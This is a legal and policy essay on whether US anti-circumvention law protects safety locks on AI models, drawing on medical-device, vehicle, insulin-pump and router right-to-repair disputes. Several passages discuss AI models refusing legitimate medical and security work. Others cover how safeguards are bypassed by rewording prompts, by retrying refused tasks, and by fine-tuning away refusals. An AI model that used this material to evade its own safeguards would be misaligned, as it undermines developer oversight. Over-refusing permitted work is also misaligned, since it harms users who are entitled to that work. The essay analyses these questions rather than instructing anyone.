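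Whether the model was trained lawfully may also affect the answer. Giella reports that the courts have not settled whether training on copyrighted material is fair use. US law denies copyright to any part of a new work that uses older material unlawfully. If a court found the training unlawful and also regarded the weights as a work based on the training texts, the developer's own copyright claim could be weaker. This is an inference from the statute, and both conditions are uncertain.

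Human programmers write much of what surrounds the weights, such as the code that runs the model. The Register thought copyright likely protects at least some of the programs in a hosted system. But the lock has to control access to the copyrighted work itself, so a developer cannot rely on copyright in one file to protect another.

### Three locks compared

The Register examined only hosted models. The table's answers for the other two locks are inferences from the statute, her 2024 reasoning, and the earlier cases about garage doors, toner cartridges and World of Warcraft.

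| Lock | Is there a protected work? | Does the lock control access to it? | Does the user circumvent the lock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on a hosted model | Probably some of the provider's programs; undecided for the model | No, according to the Register; sometimes, according to NTIA | Not by rewording a prompt, according to the Register |
| Encrypted weights inside a device | Probably the device's software; undecided for the weights | Yes (inference) | Yes, by decrypting them (inference) |
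| Downloadable weights trained to resist change | Undecided | Probably not (inference) | Probably not (inference) |

### A filter on a hosted model

The Register pointed out that a hosted system may place other programs between the user and the model, so it is unclear whether the user ever gains access to the model in the legal sense. A prompt that gets past the filter produces a different answer but gives the user no more of the model's code or weights.

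A password given only to vetted users is closer to a true access control. Anthropic, for example, offers its less restricted Mythos models only to approved customers. But a biologist at the hospital laboratory who borrowed an approved colleague's password might not be circumventing that control. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a federal court in New York held that a company had not committed circumvention when it used somebody else's password to enter a competitor's online service, because the password was genuine. If other courts agree, Section 1201 gives providers little help against shared accounts, although it could still apply to a thief who hacks into the server and copies the weights.

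### Encrypted weights inside a device

Now suppose the laboratory buys a sequencing machine with a built-in model that identifies bacteria. The manufacturer has encrypted the weights, and a chip in the machine decrypts them whenever the model runs. The laboratory wants to retrain the model on local strains, so it first has to extract the weights in readable form.

Encrypting a model's weights resembles encrypting a DVD. The decryption key is information that the machine applies, with the manufacturer's authority, to get access to the weights, and the laboratory would be decrypting them without that authority. The manufacturer's weak point is copyright, because if the encryption protects only the weights, and weights have no copyright, the laboratory has not broken a lock on a protected work.

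A manufacturer could avoid this problem by encrypting the weights together with the machine's ordinary software. Anyone who decrypted the package would gain access to a program that copyright does protect. The judges in *Chamberlain* worried about manufacturers using a little copyrighted code in this way, and they would ask whether the laboratory's retraining was connected to infringement. Under *MDY*, that connection would not matter. The laboratory could also argue from *Lexmark* that encrypting the weights in one machine does very little to control access to them if the manufacturer also publishes them for download.

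The current exemptions for medical device repair and security research do not seem to cover the laboratory's retraining. Adding local strains to a model that works as designed is hardly a repair, and it does not test for a security flaw. Such a laboratory would therefore have a use for a new exemption, provided that its retraining did not infringe copyright.

The answer could change if the manufacturer encrypted only the small part of the model that matters for safety, as *Gradient Immunity* proposed. Decrypting that part would probably be circumvention. But a user who deleted it and trained a replacement would never access the encrypted numbers, so it is hard to see which work the user would have unlocked.

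### Downloadable weights trained to resist change

Tamper-resistant weights, such as those produced by TAR, SEAM or SpecDef, have no key. Anyone with the file can read every number in it, copy it and run the model. The lock makes certain changes to the model harder, but the statutory test is whether a measure controls access to a work, and the user already has access to the whole model. The court in *Lexmark* reasoned similarly about a printer program that any buyer could read straight from the printer's memory.

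A developer might object that the Register was considering ordinary safety training, which harmless fine-tuning can damage by accident. That part of her reasoning would not apply to a lock that survives harmless fine-tuning. However, her more basic point was that a measure must require some information, process or treatment before it grants access. Nothing a user could supply, with or without the developer's authority, would open these locks.

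The developer might also argue that the lock controls access to the dangerous knowledge inside the model. But copyright does not protect facts about viruses, and a model trained on filtered text may never have contained them. The laboratory is adding new material when it teaches such a model virology from its own records.

The ban on tools in section 1201(b) is a bigger legal risk. It applies to measures that limit the exercise of a copyright owner's rights, including the right to make adapted versions of a work. If copyright covers weights, a lock that obstructs fine-tuning arguably limits adaptation. Section 1201 would still allow the laboratory to fine-tune the model, because it does not ban the act of breaking this kind of lock. But someone who published a program designed to defeat the lock might be liable, and the triennial rulemaking cannot exempt tools. This reading is untested, and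 it looks weaker where the developer's licence permits users to modify the model.

An exemption would probably achieve nothing for the laboratory. Section 1201 does not appear to forbid the laboratory from fine-tuning a downloaded model, and permission to break a lock does not supply the technical means to do it. A petition would also face the same causation objection as the 2024 petition did.

### What binds users instead

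Terms of service are the main constraint on people who use hosted models. They can forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and the provider can enforce them immediately by closing the account. The Hacking Policy Council complained that account bans can extend to a person's email address, internet address and credit card. A provider may also sue for breach of contract. After the study by Marcus and Southen, Midjourney added a warning that it might take legal action against users who try to violate intellectual property rights. The Register found no evidence, however, that Midjourney had threatened Southen with a claim under Section 1201.

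The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against computer misuse, bans accessing a computer without authorisation or in excess of it. If breaking a website's terms of service were enough to exceed authorisation, much research on hosted models would be a crime. NTIA cites two decisions against that reading. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to give false information to job websites to test for racial and gender discrimination. A federal trial court held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms does not violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer's misuse of a database, the Supreme Court warned that a broad reading would make millions of ordinary people criminals.

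A researcher who returns after a ban has less certain legal protection. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. The decision predates *Van Buren* and involved a business that collected users' data, but a provider could cite it against someone who keeps opening new accounts. An exemption from Section 1201 would not be a defence. NTIA's own draft stated that research covered by the exemption could still be illegal under the Act.

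The Act is much less relevant to open weights. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own computers is not accessing anyone else's. The same should normally be true of a sequencing machine that it owns outright, though perhaps not of one that it leases and that the manufacturer operates remotely.

With open weights, the licence matters most. Ergo's licence forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards, and Amazon's remedies for a breach depend on whether copyright protects the weights. If it does, users need permission to copy or adapt them, which the licence grants on certain terms. Under *MDY*, breaking a term that limits this permission can infringe copyright, but only if the user also does something reserved to the copyright owner, such as adapting the work. If the term is only a promise, the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

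Under this distinction, fine-tuning Ergo to remove its refusals might be infringement, because it adapts the weights. Using the unaltered model for medical decisions without the required human oversight would more likely be a breach of contract.

If weights have no copyright, the licence can only work as a contract, and a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. A hospital that downloads Ergo from Amazon and accepts the licence has agreed to it, but Amazon would have trouble enforcing it against someone who later downloads an altered copy from Hugging Face and may not have agreed to anything. An exemption from Section 1201 would not release the hospital from its agreement, so the hospital would still need Amazon's permission or a model with a more permissive licence.

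## Safety arguments in the right-to-repair disputes

Manufacturers of hospital scanners, tractors and wireless routers have all defended digital locks partly as safety measures. In these disputes, regulators examined the claims or users got past the locks, so the arguments can be checked against the record.

The strength of a safety argument depends largely on whether the user wants to repair the product or modify it. Repair restores a product to its maker's specification, while modification changes the specification. A technician repairs a scanner by replacing its worn X-ray tube and recalibrating the machine, but modifies it by reprogramming it to exceed the approved dose. Safety arguments against repair have mostly lacked evidence. Arguments against modification are better supported, and fine-tuning a model is nearly always modification.

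### The medical device exemption of 2021

To find out why a medical scanner has stopped working, a technician may need its error logs and configuration files. DOTmed, a trade site for medical equipment, lists these among the material at stake in the dispute. Manufacturers can lock the files so that only their own staff can open them. A hospital that prefers to use its own technicians or an independent repair company then has to break the lock or do without the files.

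In the rulemaking that began in 2020, two independent companies, Summit Imaging and Transtate Equipment, asked the Copyright Office for an exemption that would let them break locks on medical devices for diagnosis, maintenance and repair, and access manuals and other servicing files stored on the machines. According to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control Technologies* (2021), opponents replied that authorised repair services were adequate and that the independent companies would harm the market for devices. Opponents also warned of danger to patients, weaker cybersecurity and interference with manufacturers' duties to regulators.

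The Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance (MITA), a manufacturers' association, put the safety case most strongly. TechNation, a magazine for equipment technicians, quoted its warning that the exemption would be a licence for "unregulated third-party servicers to hack sensitive technology". MITA argued that independent companies do not face the same federal requirements on quality control, training and reporting as manufacturers. This difference in regulation is a reason to suspect that independent repairs are worse, but it does not show that they are.

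The Register recommended the exemption anyway, and the Librarian adopted it in October 2021. The exemption covers lawfully acquired devices, and only where breaking the lock is necessary for diagnosis, maintenance or repair. The Register turned down a broader request, backed by NTIA, for a single repair exemption covering every kind of device with software. She extended the general repair exemption only to products designed mainly for consumers, so medical devices got a separate exemption.

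### What the FDA found

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had already reviewed the quality of repairs in a May 2018 report. It examined complaints, published studies, outside analyses, and reports of suspected device-related deaths, injuries and malfunctions. The FDA concluded that many manufacturers and many independent companies did safe, effective work, that the health system could not function properly without the independents, and that the evidence did not justify new rules for them.

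The FDA said it had too little evidence to tell whether there was a widespread problem, so its report did not establish that independent repair is safe. MedDeviceGuide's *Medical Device Right to Repair*, a trade guide, notes that the report did find individual cases of poor servicing, by manufacturers as well as independents. If independent companies have weaker reporting duties, as MITA says, some injuries from their repairs may be missing from the data. But hospitals must themselves report deaths involving devices, so deaths are less likely to have gone unrecorded.

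In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, also reviewed repair restrictions in several industries, including medical devices. According to the trade guide, the FTC found little evidence to support the manufacturers' reasons for the restrictions.

The Copyright Office asked for the FDA's views before deciding on the exemption. In an August 2021 letter, the FDA said it did not share the view that breaking locks solely for repair would "necessarily and materially jeopardize" the safety of devices by weakening their cybersecurity. That wording leaves room for some added risk. But the FDA also said that people who service devices may be well placed to find security flaws and help fix them, a benefit the manufacturers had left out of their warning.

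When the exemption came up for renewal in 2024, some of those involved asked the FDA whether it had changed its mind. It had not, and its June letter, *Proposed Renewal of 17 U.S.C. 1201 Exemption* (2024), repeated its view on cybersecurity and called maintenance and repair critical to the continued safe use of devices. The letter defined the aim of such work as making a device perform to its original specifications and any authorised changes to them.

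The FDA supported the exemption only for repair. It understood the exemption to exclude modifications that could substantially change a device's performance, safety or purpose. In a 2021 letter, it had explained that exempting such changes could raise safety concerns it had not addressed and affect whether a device needed a new marketing authorisation.

By June 2024 the exemption had been in force for more than two and a half years, and the FDA's letter mentioned no injuries from repairs made under it. This is mildly reassuring, but a study that counted the repairs and tracked the repaired machines would be stronger evidence. The FDA described no such study and relied mainly on its earlier work.

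### The manufacturers' lawsuit

MITA and AdvaMed, another manufacturers' association, sued the Library of Congress in February 2022. A federal trial court dismissed the case the next year because it held that the Library was part of Congress, not an agency whose rules people can challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress*, 2024). In June 2024 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reversed the dismissal and told the trial court to consider the challenge to the exemption.

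AdvaMed said the appeal ruling "Enhances Patient Safety" and described its lawsuit as an effort to stop unregulated companies from hacking into life-saving devices. The appeals court had decided only that courts could review the Librarian's rules. The case that followed was about copyright, specifically whether the Librarian had reasonably treated repair as fair use.

Trial judge Beryl Howell ruled for the Library in July 2025, finding its explanations "thorough and well-reasoned", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anti-Hacking Exemption for Medical Device Repair Upheld Again* (2025). The associations appealed again. Bloomberg Government's *Med Tech Groups’ Device Exemption Challenge Meets Wary Court* (2026) described a nearly two-hour hearing in May before sceptical judges.

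On 1 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exemption. The opinion, which LAW.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026) reproduces, goes through the four questions that US courts ask about fair use:

- **Purpose of the use.** The manufacturers wrote the software to operate a working device, and repairers use it to get a broken one working again. The court accepted that this was a new purpose. Repairers do charge for their work, but they sell labour and expertise, not copies of the software.
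- **Nature of the work.** Both sides agreed that the software is functional. Copyright protects functional works less strongly than a novel or a film.
- **Amount used.** Repairers may need to copy a whole program, but they need all of it for the repair, and the exemption does not let them keep copies for use on other machines.
- **Effect on the market.** Independent companies take repair business from manufacturers. That does not reduce demand for the devices or their operating software, which is the loss that copyright law is concerned with.

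The first answer is the weakest, because restoring a scanner so that it runs as designed arguably serves the same purpose as running it. The manufacturers made this argument, relying on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a commercial use with the same purpose as the original is less likely to be fair. They lost partly because of their own submissions to the Copyright Office. In court they argued that the locked material included repair software that they licensed separately, but they had given the Office no evidence of this. One association had even told the Office that there was no market for imaging software apart from the devices.

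The court also had to decide only whether the Librarian had acted unreasonably on the evidence submitted, not whether any particular repair was fair use. It did not consider patient safety in its reasoning.

### The review that began in October 2026

On 28 October, eight weeks after the ruling, the Copyright Office singled out the medical exemption for full review. Eight organisations and individuals had petitioned to renew it, and the Office set aside one petition because it was only two brief sentences long. Gayed reports that four comments opposed renewal and one supported it. The opponents were AdvaMed, the device maker Philips, and a coalition of film, music and video game associations.

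AdvaMed had opposed renewal in 2024 too, but the U.S. Copyright Office recorded its comment as late, and the Register renewed the exemption. This time AdvaMed submitted sworn declarations from device executives, who stated that diagnostic software and maintenance documents are different works from the software that operates a device, that different locks protect them, and that manufacturers sell or license them separately.

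This was the evidence the court had found missing. The Office concluded that the evidence "may cast uncertainty on the current reliability of the existing administrative record" and moved the exemption into the full procedure. If servicing software is a product with its own customers, a repairer who breaks into it without paying is using it for its original purpose and may be taking a sale from its owner. That could change the answers on two of the four fair use factors.

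As Gayed describes it, none of this evidence concerns injured patients or hacked hospitals. The manufacturers' most successful argument in five years has been about who may sell servicing software. They could win the review without proving that independent repair is dangerous. The FDA's support would not preserve the exemption if the Register decided that the repairs infringe copyright.

Repairers also make safety arguments. Trimedx, which services hospital equipment, told the Office that a lock had once left it to choose between the manufacturer's inflated prices and "leaving the device inoperable". AMT Imaging Solutions, another independent company, warned that patients would wait longer when equipment fails. A broken scanner can harm patients by delaying a diagnosis, so a lock that prevents bad repairs may still make hospitals less safe overall. However, both companies earn money from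 repairs, and neither statement includes figures on delays.

The exemption remains in force until October 2027. Its supporters now have to prove their case again, including on separate servicing software, and the Register could narrow the exemption to operating software instead of dropping it.

### Cars, trucks and tractors

In July 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed a copyright exemption that would let owners bypass the locks on vehicle software, fearing that they would reprogram their engines for more power and exceed the legal emissions limits. Two months later, it accused Volkswagen of programming about 482,000 American diesel cars to run cleanly during emissions tests and pollute far more on the road. The locks had not prevented this tampering because the manufacturer had done it. Outside researchers had uncovered the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust.

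The Librarian granted the exemption that October but delayed it for a year so that the EPA and other agencies could prepare. It is broader than the medical exemption because it lets owners of cars, trucks and farm machinery break software locks to modify a vehicle's functions as well as to repair the vehicle.

The EPA's fear was well founded. In 2020 its enforcement staff estimated that people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade, and that these trucks would emit over 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides during their lifetimes. This estimate is the clearest evidence of large-scale harm from modification in any of these disputes.

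The exemption is harder to blame, because much of the tampering took place before it took effect in late 2016, and federal pollution law banned the tampering throughout. Many owners and garages used commercial tuning products made for the purpose, and an exemption from Section 1201 does not legalise selling them. The truck figures still count against the belief that few people will misuse software once they can change it. They also show that a legal ban on modification can fail when the tools are easy to buy.

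If a sensor in a modern diesel tractor's exhaust system fails, the software may cut the engine's power until someone fixes the fault and clears it. A farmer who has to wait for a dealer's technician during harvest can lose part of a crop. John Deere, the largest US maker of farm machinery, let only authorised dealers use its full diagnostic software and cited safety and emissions among its reasons for limiting what owners could do.

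In January 2023 Deere signed an agreement with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' organisation, promising owners and independent mechanics better access to tools and manuals. The agreement did not allow them to override safety features or emissions controls, so Deere was in effect offering repair but not modification. The FTC and two states nevertheless sued Deere in January 2025, alleging that the company had used its control of the software to monopolise repairs.

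By then the EPA, which had asked for the lock in 2015, had withdrawn its support for part of the manufacturers' case. Its head wrote to the National Farmers Union in August 2023 that the rules against tampering with emissions controls did not justify keeping owners from repairing their equipment. In February 2026 the agency went further and issued guidance that distinguishes between users by what they do with the machine. Under that guidance, pollution law allows people to override emissions controls temporarily when a repair requires it, but an owner who switches them off permanently is still breaking the law.

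The copyright exemption has meanwhile expanded. In 2021 the Librarian added boats and removed the condition that users comply with other laws, which still apply. Opponents had wanted to keep the condition. The Motor & Equipment Manufacturers Association, which represents parts suppliers, told the Copyright Office that the exemption had protected competition "while mitigating risks to intellectual property and vehicle safety". Its members profit from independent repair, so it has an interest in supporting the exemption, but they would also have suffered from a wave of accidents caused by botched software. The Office intends to renew the exemption in 2027 despite concerns from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group.

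### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes have modified their own medical devices, and researchers have tested the modified devices in a clinical trial. An insulin pump delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin. In the mid-2010s, patients worked out how to connect certain older Medtronic pumps to a glucose sensor and a small computer or phone, which adjusted the insulin every few minutes. No manufacturer was selling a comparable automatic system when the first patients built theirs.

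Patients who control an insulin pump with software its maker never approved are modifying the device, and the modification is dangerous because too much insulin can kill. In May 2019 the FDA warned patients against unauthorised combinations of devices after a report that one user had received an overdose and needed medical treatment.

The patients could connect to the old pumps because the pumps' radio link was poorly protected. In June 2019 Medtronic recalled the affected models because a nearby attacker could have used the same weakness to change the dose. About 4,000 Americans may still have been using them. A manufacturer that fixed the flaw would have made the pumps safer from attack but also taken away a useful treatment.

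In 2022 Burnside and colleagues published a trial of open-source insulin software in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They assigned 97 children and adults either to a system that used the software to adjust insulin automatically or to a pump and sensor without automatic adjustment. After 24 weeks, the automatic group's blood sugar was in the target range 71.2% of the time, up from 61.2%. In the comparison group, time in range fell from 57.7% to 54.5%. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little insulin.

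The trial is good evidence for the software but weaker evidence for breaking into pumps, because the researchers used a pump supplied for the study and gave participants support that a patient working alone at home might not have. The FDA had good reason to worry about the patients' modifications, but after testing, one of their projects led to an app, Tidepool Loop, which the agency cleared in January 2023.

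The copyright exemption for patients' devices covers access to data, such as glucose readings, but not changing the pump's behaviour, as these users did. Until 2021 it applied only to devices at least partly implanted in the body, and only when patients picked up signals the device was already sending. That year the Librarian of Congress dropped both limits and allowed other people to act on a patient's behalf.

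The FDA supported the change because it thought such access was unlikely to weaken cybersecurity unless a patient chose to weaken it, and then only on that patient's own device. The same reasoning applies to modified pumps. The person who takes the risk has agreed to it and stands to benefit, whereas the fumes from a modified truck affect everyone nearby.

### Wireless routers

Wireless routers share the airwaves with other equipment, including the weather radar that warns airports of dangerous winds. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator, penalised internet providers whose equipment interfered with that radar. Then in 2014 it required makers of routers that use the relevant frequencies to stop users from changing the radio settings beyond approved limits.

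The FCC's rule covered only a router's radio, but its guidance asked manufacturers how they would keep out a well-known open-source replacement for router software. Many people read this as a call to lock the whole device. The FCC revised the guidance in late 2015 and said it had not intended this. By then TP-Link, a large manufacturer, had begun to block all replacement software, because locking the whole device is cheaper than locking only the radio.

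In 2016 TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle an FCC case over routers whose original software let users exceed the power limits through ordinary settings. As part of the settlement, it agreed to work with open-source developers so that people could install other software on its routers. Linksys, another manufacturer, kept the radio limits in a separate part of the memory on some of its models and left the rest of the software open. Both arrangements kept the protection the FCC had asked for and left owners in control of everything else.

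Owners also had a safety argument, since manufacturers stop updating old routers and replacement software can fix security flaws that would otherwise remain. When the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, asked for an exemption in the 2021 proceeding, the dispute was mainly about its scope. Licensors of disc encryption feared that the phrase "other networking devices" would cover anything with Wi-Fi, including game consoles. The Conservancy then limited its request to dedicated equipment such as routers, switches and modems, and the opponents did not dispute that definition.

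The U.S. Register of Copyrights found that owners had no workable way to install free software on these devices without breaking the lock, and that installing it was probably lawful. The Copyright Office now plans to renew the exemption without a full review. The exemption does not change the radio rules, so a person who uses it to boost a router's signal beyond the limit still breaks them.

### Whether fine-tuning is repair

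Model weights do not wear out, and an owner whose copy becomes corrupted can download another, so AI models rarely need repair in the ordinary sense. People fine-tune a model to make it do something the released version does not.

The FDA distinguishes servicing a device from remanufacturing it, which means altering its intended use or significantly changing its safety or performance. RAPS's *FTC to focus enforcement action on illegal repair*, an article from a society of regulatory specialists, reports the agency's view in 2021 that many software updates count as remanufacturing. These are updates that change the software's architecture or requirements, or introduce "unresolved abnormalities". The distinction can be hard to apply, and the FDA has acknowledged a lack of clarity about it.

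Fine-tuning would usually count as remanufacturing by that standard because it is meant to change performance and often has side effects that nobody has fully traced, such as refusals that weaken after training on harmless data. The table applies the distinction to changes users might make to an open-weight model. The classifications are inferences, since the FDA was writing about medical devices.

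| Change to the model | Repair or modification? |
|---|---|
| Restoring refusals that earlier fine-tuning weakened by accident | Repair |
| Stopping refusals of harmless questions that the developer meant the model to answer | Arguably repair |
| Teaching it a hospital's letter format | Modification, usually minor |
| Teaching it virology that the developer left out on purpose | Modification |
| Removing all refusals | Modification |

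The second row contains the best argument that fine-tuning can be repair. Suppose a developer advertises a model for medical work and says that it will refuse only dangerous requests. If the model then refuses to discuss a child's inherited metabolic disorder, it does not meet the developer's own description. A hospital that trains away the refusal is making the model work as advertised, much as a mechanic restores a tractor's power by clearing a false alarm.

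The SEAM experiment with sensitive but harmless prompts suggests that users can make this kind of correction without doing much other damage to the model. The unprotected model lost more of its proper refusals than the locked one, so the right kind of lock might even make the correction safer.

However, the reply depends on what the developer intended. Doctors had good reason to complain about Fable 5's refusals at launch, but Anthropic had blocked almost all biology on purpose, so the model was refusing largely as designed. Someone who removed such a block from an open-weight model would be overruling a precaution, not correcting a fault. A developer could also describe its safeguards so broadly that no refusal counted as a mistake, just as a device maker could try to write a specification that rules out other companies' parts.

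The reply fails for knowledge that a developer left out. A vaccine group that adds the missing viral genomes to Evo 2, for example, is changing the specification. The group may well be right to do so. Modifying a product is not in itself unsafe, as the insulin trial showed, but the maker's safety tests no longer apply to the modified product, so someone has to test it again.

Even a user who only wants to correct wrongful refusals would need some way to prove that the model still refuses dangerous requests. A technician who repairs a scanner can check it against the manufacturer's tolerances. Mistral publishes a refusal rate for Large 4 that could serve the same purpose if users could run the same test after fine-tuning. That rate would cover only computer attacks, so a hospital laboratory would need an equivalent for biology.

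## How to weigh a safety lock against the uses it blocks

A safety lock is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the value of the legitimate uses it blocks. Today's locks on downloadable models probably fail that test, because attackers can remove them or switch to a similar model without one. A more durable lock on a narrow subject could pass, and would pass more easily if some users were exempt.

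### The argument for a lock

The argument has four premises:

1. Some modifications of a model enable grave harm.
2. The lock makes that harm materially less likely.
3. People who intend the harm cannot easily get equivalent help elsewhere.
4. The legitimate uses that the lock blocks are worth less than the harm it prevents.

Sceptics doubt that modified models enable grave harm, because so few cases are on record. Nathan Lambert made this point about GLM-5.3 in early October, but by the end of the month he was asking *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He describes "Black October", a wave of critical software flaws disclosed in between, as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. But disclosed flaws are not attacks, and finding them does not require a modified model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) comes closer to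 an actual case, reporting that attackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

The clearest harm from modification so far involves images. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This harm is grave, and it falls on people other than those who modified the model.

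The evidence on attacks that could kill many people concerns what models can do, not what anyone has done with them. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. Fine-tuning can add dangerous skill as well as remove refusals. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai improved its GLM-5.3 model's coding and agentic work solely by fine-tuning the model's predecessor, and judged the gain in hacking ability large enough to delay releasing the weights for safety testing. Few attackers, however, have Z.ai's staff or computers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) rightly warns against mistaking the absence of a catastrophe for evidence of safety, though that absence isn't evidence of danger either.

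The claim that a lock makes harm less likely is the weakest of the four for downloadable models. Hossain and colleagues found a working attack on every model they tested, and *Open Technical Problems* concludes that practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". The fine-tuning also has to be onerous for everyone. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. If a professional team unlocks one copy and shares it, all the ordinary users can use it.

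Defenders of locks can reply that removing the safeguards from the largest models and running them takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. A lock that someone eventually breaks could also be useful if it holds long enough. Amazon's ordinary safeguards on Ergo lasted about a day, which is too short to be useful.

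The evidence for safeguards on hosted models is stronger. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that worked against GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, although Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks monitoring also deters attackers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he describes using a hosted model as "hiding in a panopticon", because the provider may later expose an attacker's methods and targets. He thinks GLM-5.2 freed attackers from that worry.

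### How much risk open weights add

A lock on one model achieves little if another model gives the same help without a lock. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the relevant quantity marginal risk, or how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose to society.

OpenAI used this idea before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it said it gave added harm more weight than usual because it could do little once the weights were out. It compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models and with a version of its hosted model o3 that did not refuse requests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model on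 a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well.

By that comparison the release added little risk. But the best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the comparison was reassuring only because several models had all reached a worrying level. Each developer can justify a release by pointing to the others. Ten releases that each raise the probability of some disaster by 0.3 percentage points would together raise it by about three points, even though no single release looks decisive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues both warn about this build-up, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Their framework is notable because Z.ai co-wrote it.

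How soon an equivalent unlocked model appears can partly be measured. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best of them, GLM-5.2, matched hosted models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards hardly slowed the testers, who just tried again a few times when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task.

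The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February, and well behind the strongest American hosted models. GLM-5.3 then narrowed the gap. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and released only to selected defenders.

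So a lock on a new model may deny attackers its abilities for only a few months. That can still be worthwhile against computer attacks, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and once a vulnerability is fixed, attackers can't exploit it with a later model. Delay helps less against biological attacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus, while building defences takes years. If he is right, a four-month delay would save few people unless longer-lasting protection followed.

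The wider dispute over open weights intensified in July 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and others, opposes restricting such models. The signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside scrutiny makes models safer. Google and OpenAI signed soon afterwards, leaving Anthropic as the only leading lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

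Amodei agrees with much of the letter and opposes a ban, but thinks that broad access could just as easily favour attackers. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The signatories prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Neither side claims to know how much risk open weights add, and they disagree about what to do in the meantime. Amodei has the better argument for the most capable models, because harm can only be demonstrated after a model is released.

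Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, considers open models dangerous but opposes restrictions. He argues that defenders gain more from wide access because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. He adds that attackers already have open models only a few months behind the best, and that skilled teams could break into almost any organisation even before AI. This is a good argument against restricting what everyone already has, but it is weaker for software that nobody maintains, where the defenders' numbers don't help.

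In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) adds that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority. This depends on people choosing the safer models, so a lock that also obstructs ordinary work could drive users towards the models that the safer ones were supposed to replace.

### What the blocked uses are worth

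A lock may prevent some harm but block uses that are worth more, including some that prevent harm themselves. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Hugging Face turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, because closed models had failed to help defend the company. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused the letter writer's requests to check software for security flaws.

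Refusals of this kind of defensive work should count as harms alongside attacks, since a lock that leaves a company exposed causes some of the harm it was meant to prevent. But both stories are evidence for having open models with sensible refusals, not for retraining those models.

The value lost to a safety lock is smaller than the total value of open models. It includes only work that requires changing the weights in a way the lock obstructs, and that people could not do with a prompt, another model or vetted access to a hosted model. Safety research and laboratory work on pathogens clearly include such cases, but there is less evidence that the work of clinicians and security teams does.

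### The argument for letting holders change a model

The opposing argument also has four premises, and concludes that whoever holds a model should be free to change it:

1. Outsiders cannot check a model properly unless they can modify it.
2. Freedom to modify models keeps the AI market competitive.
3. Professionals know better than a distant developer what their work requires.
4. People should not have to trust a private company to decide what a model may do.

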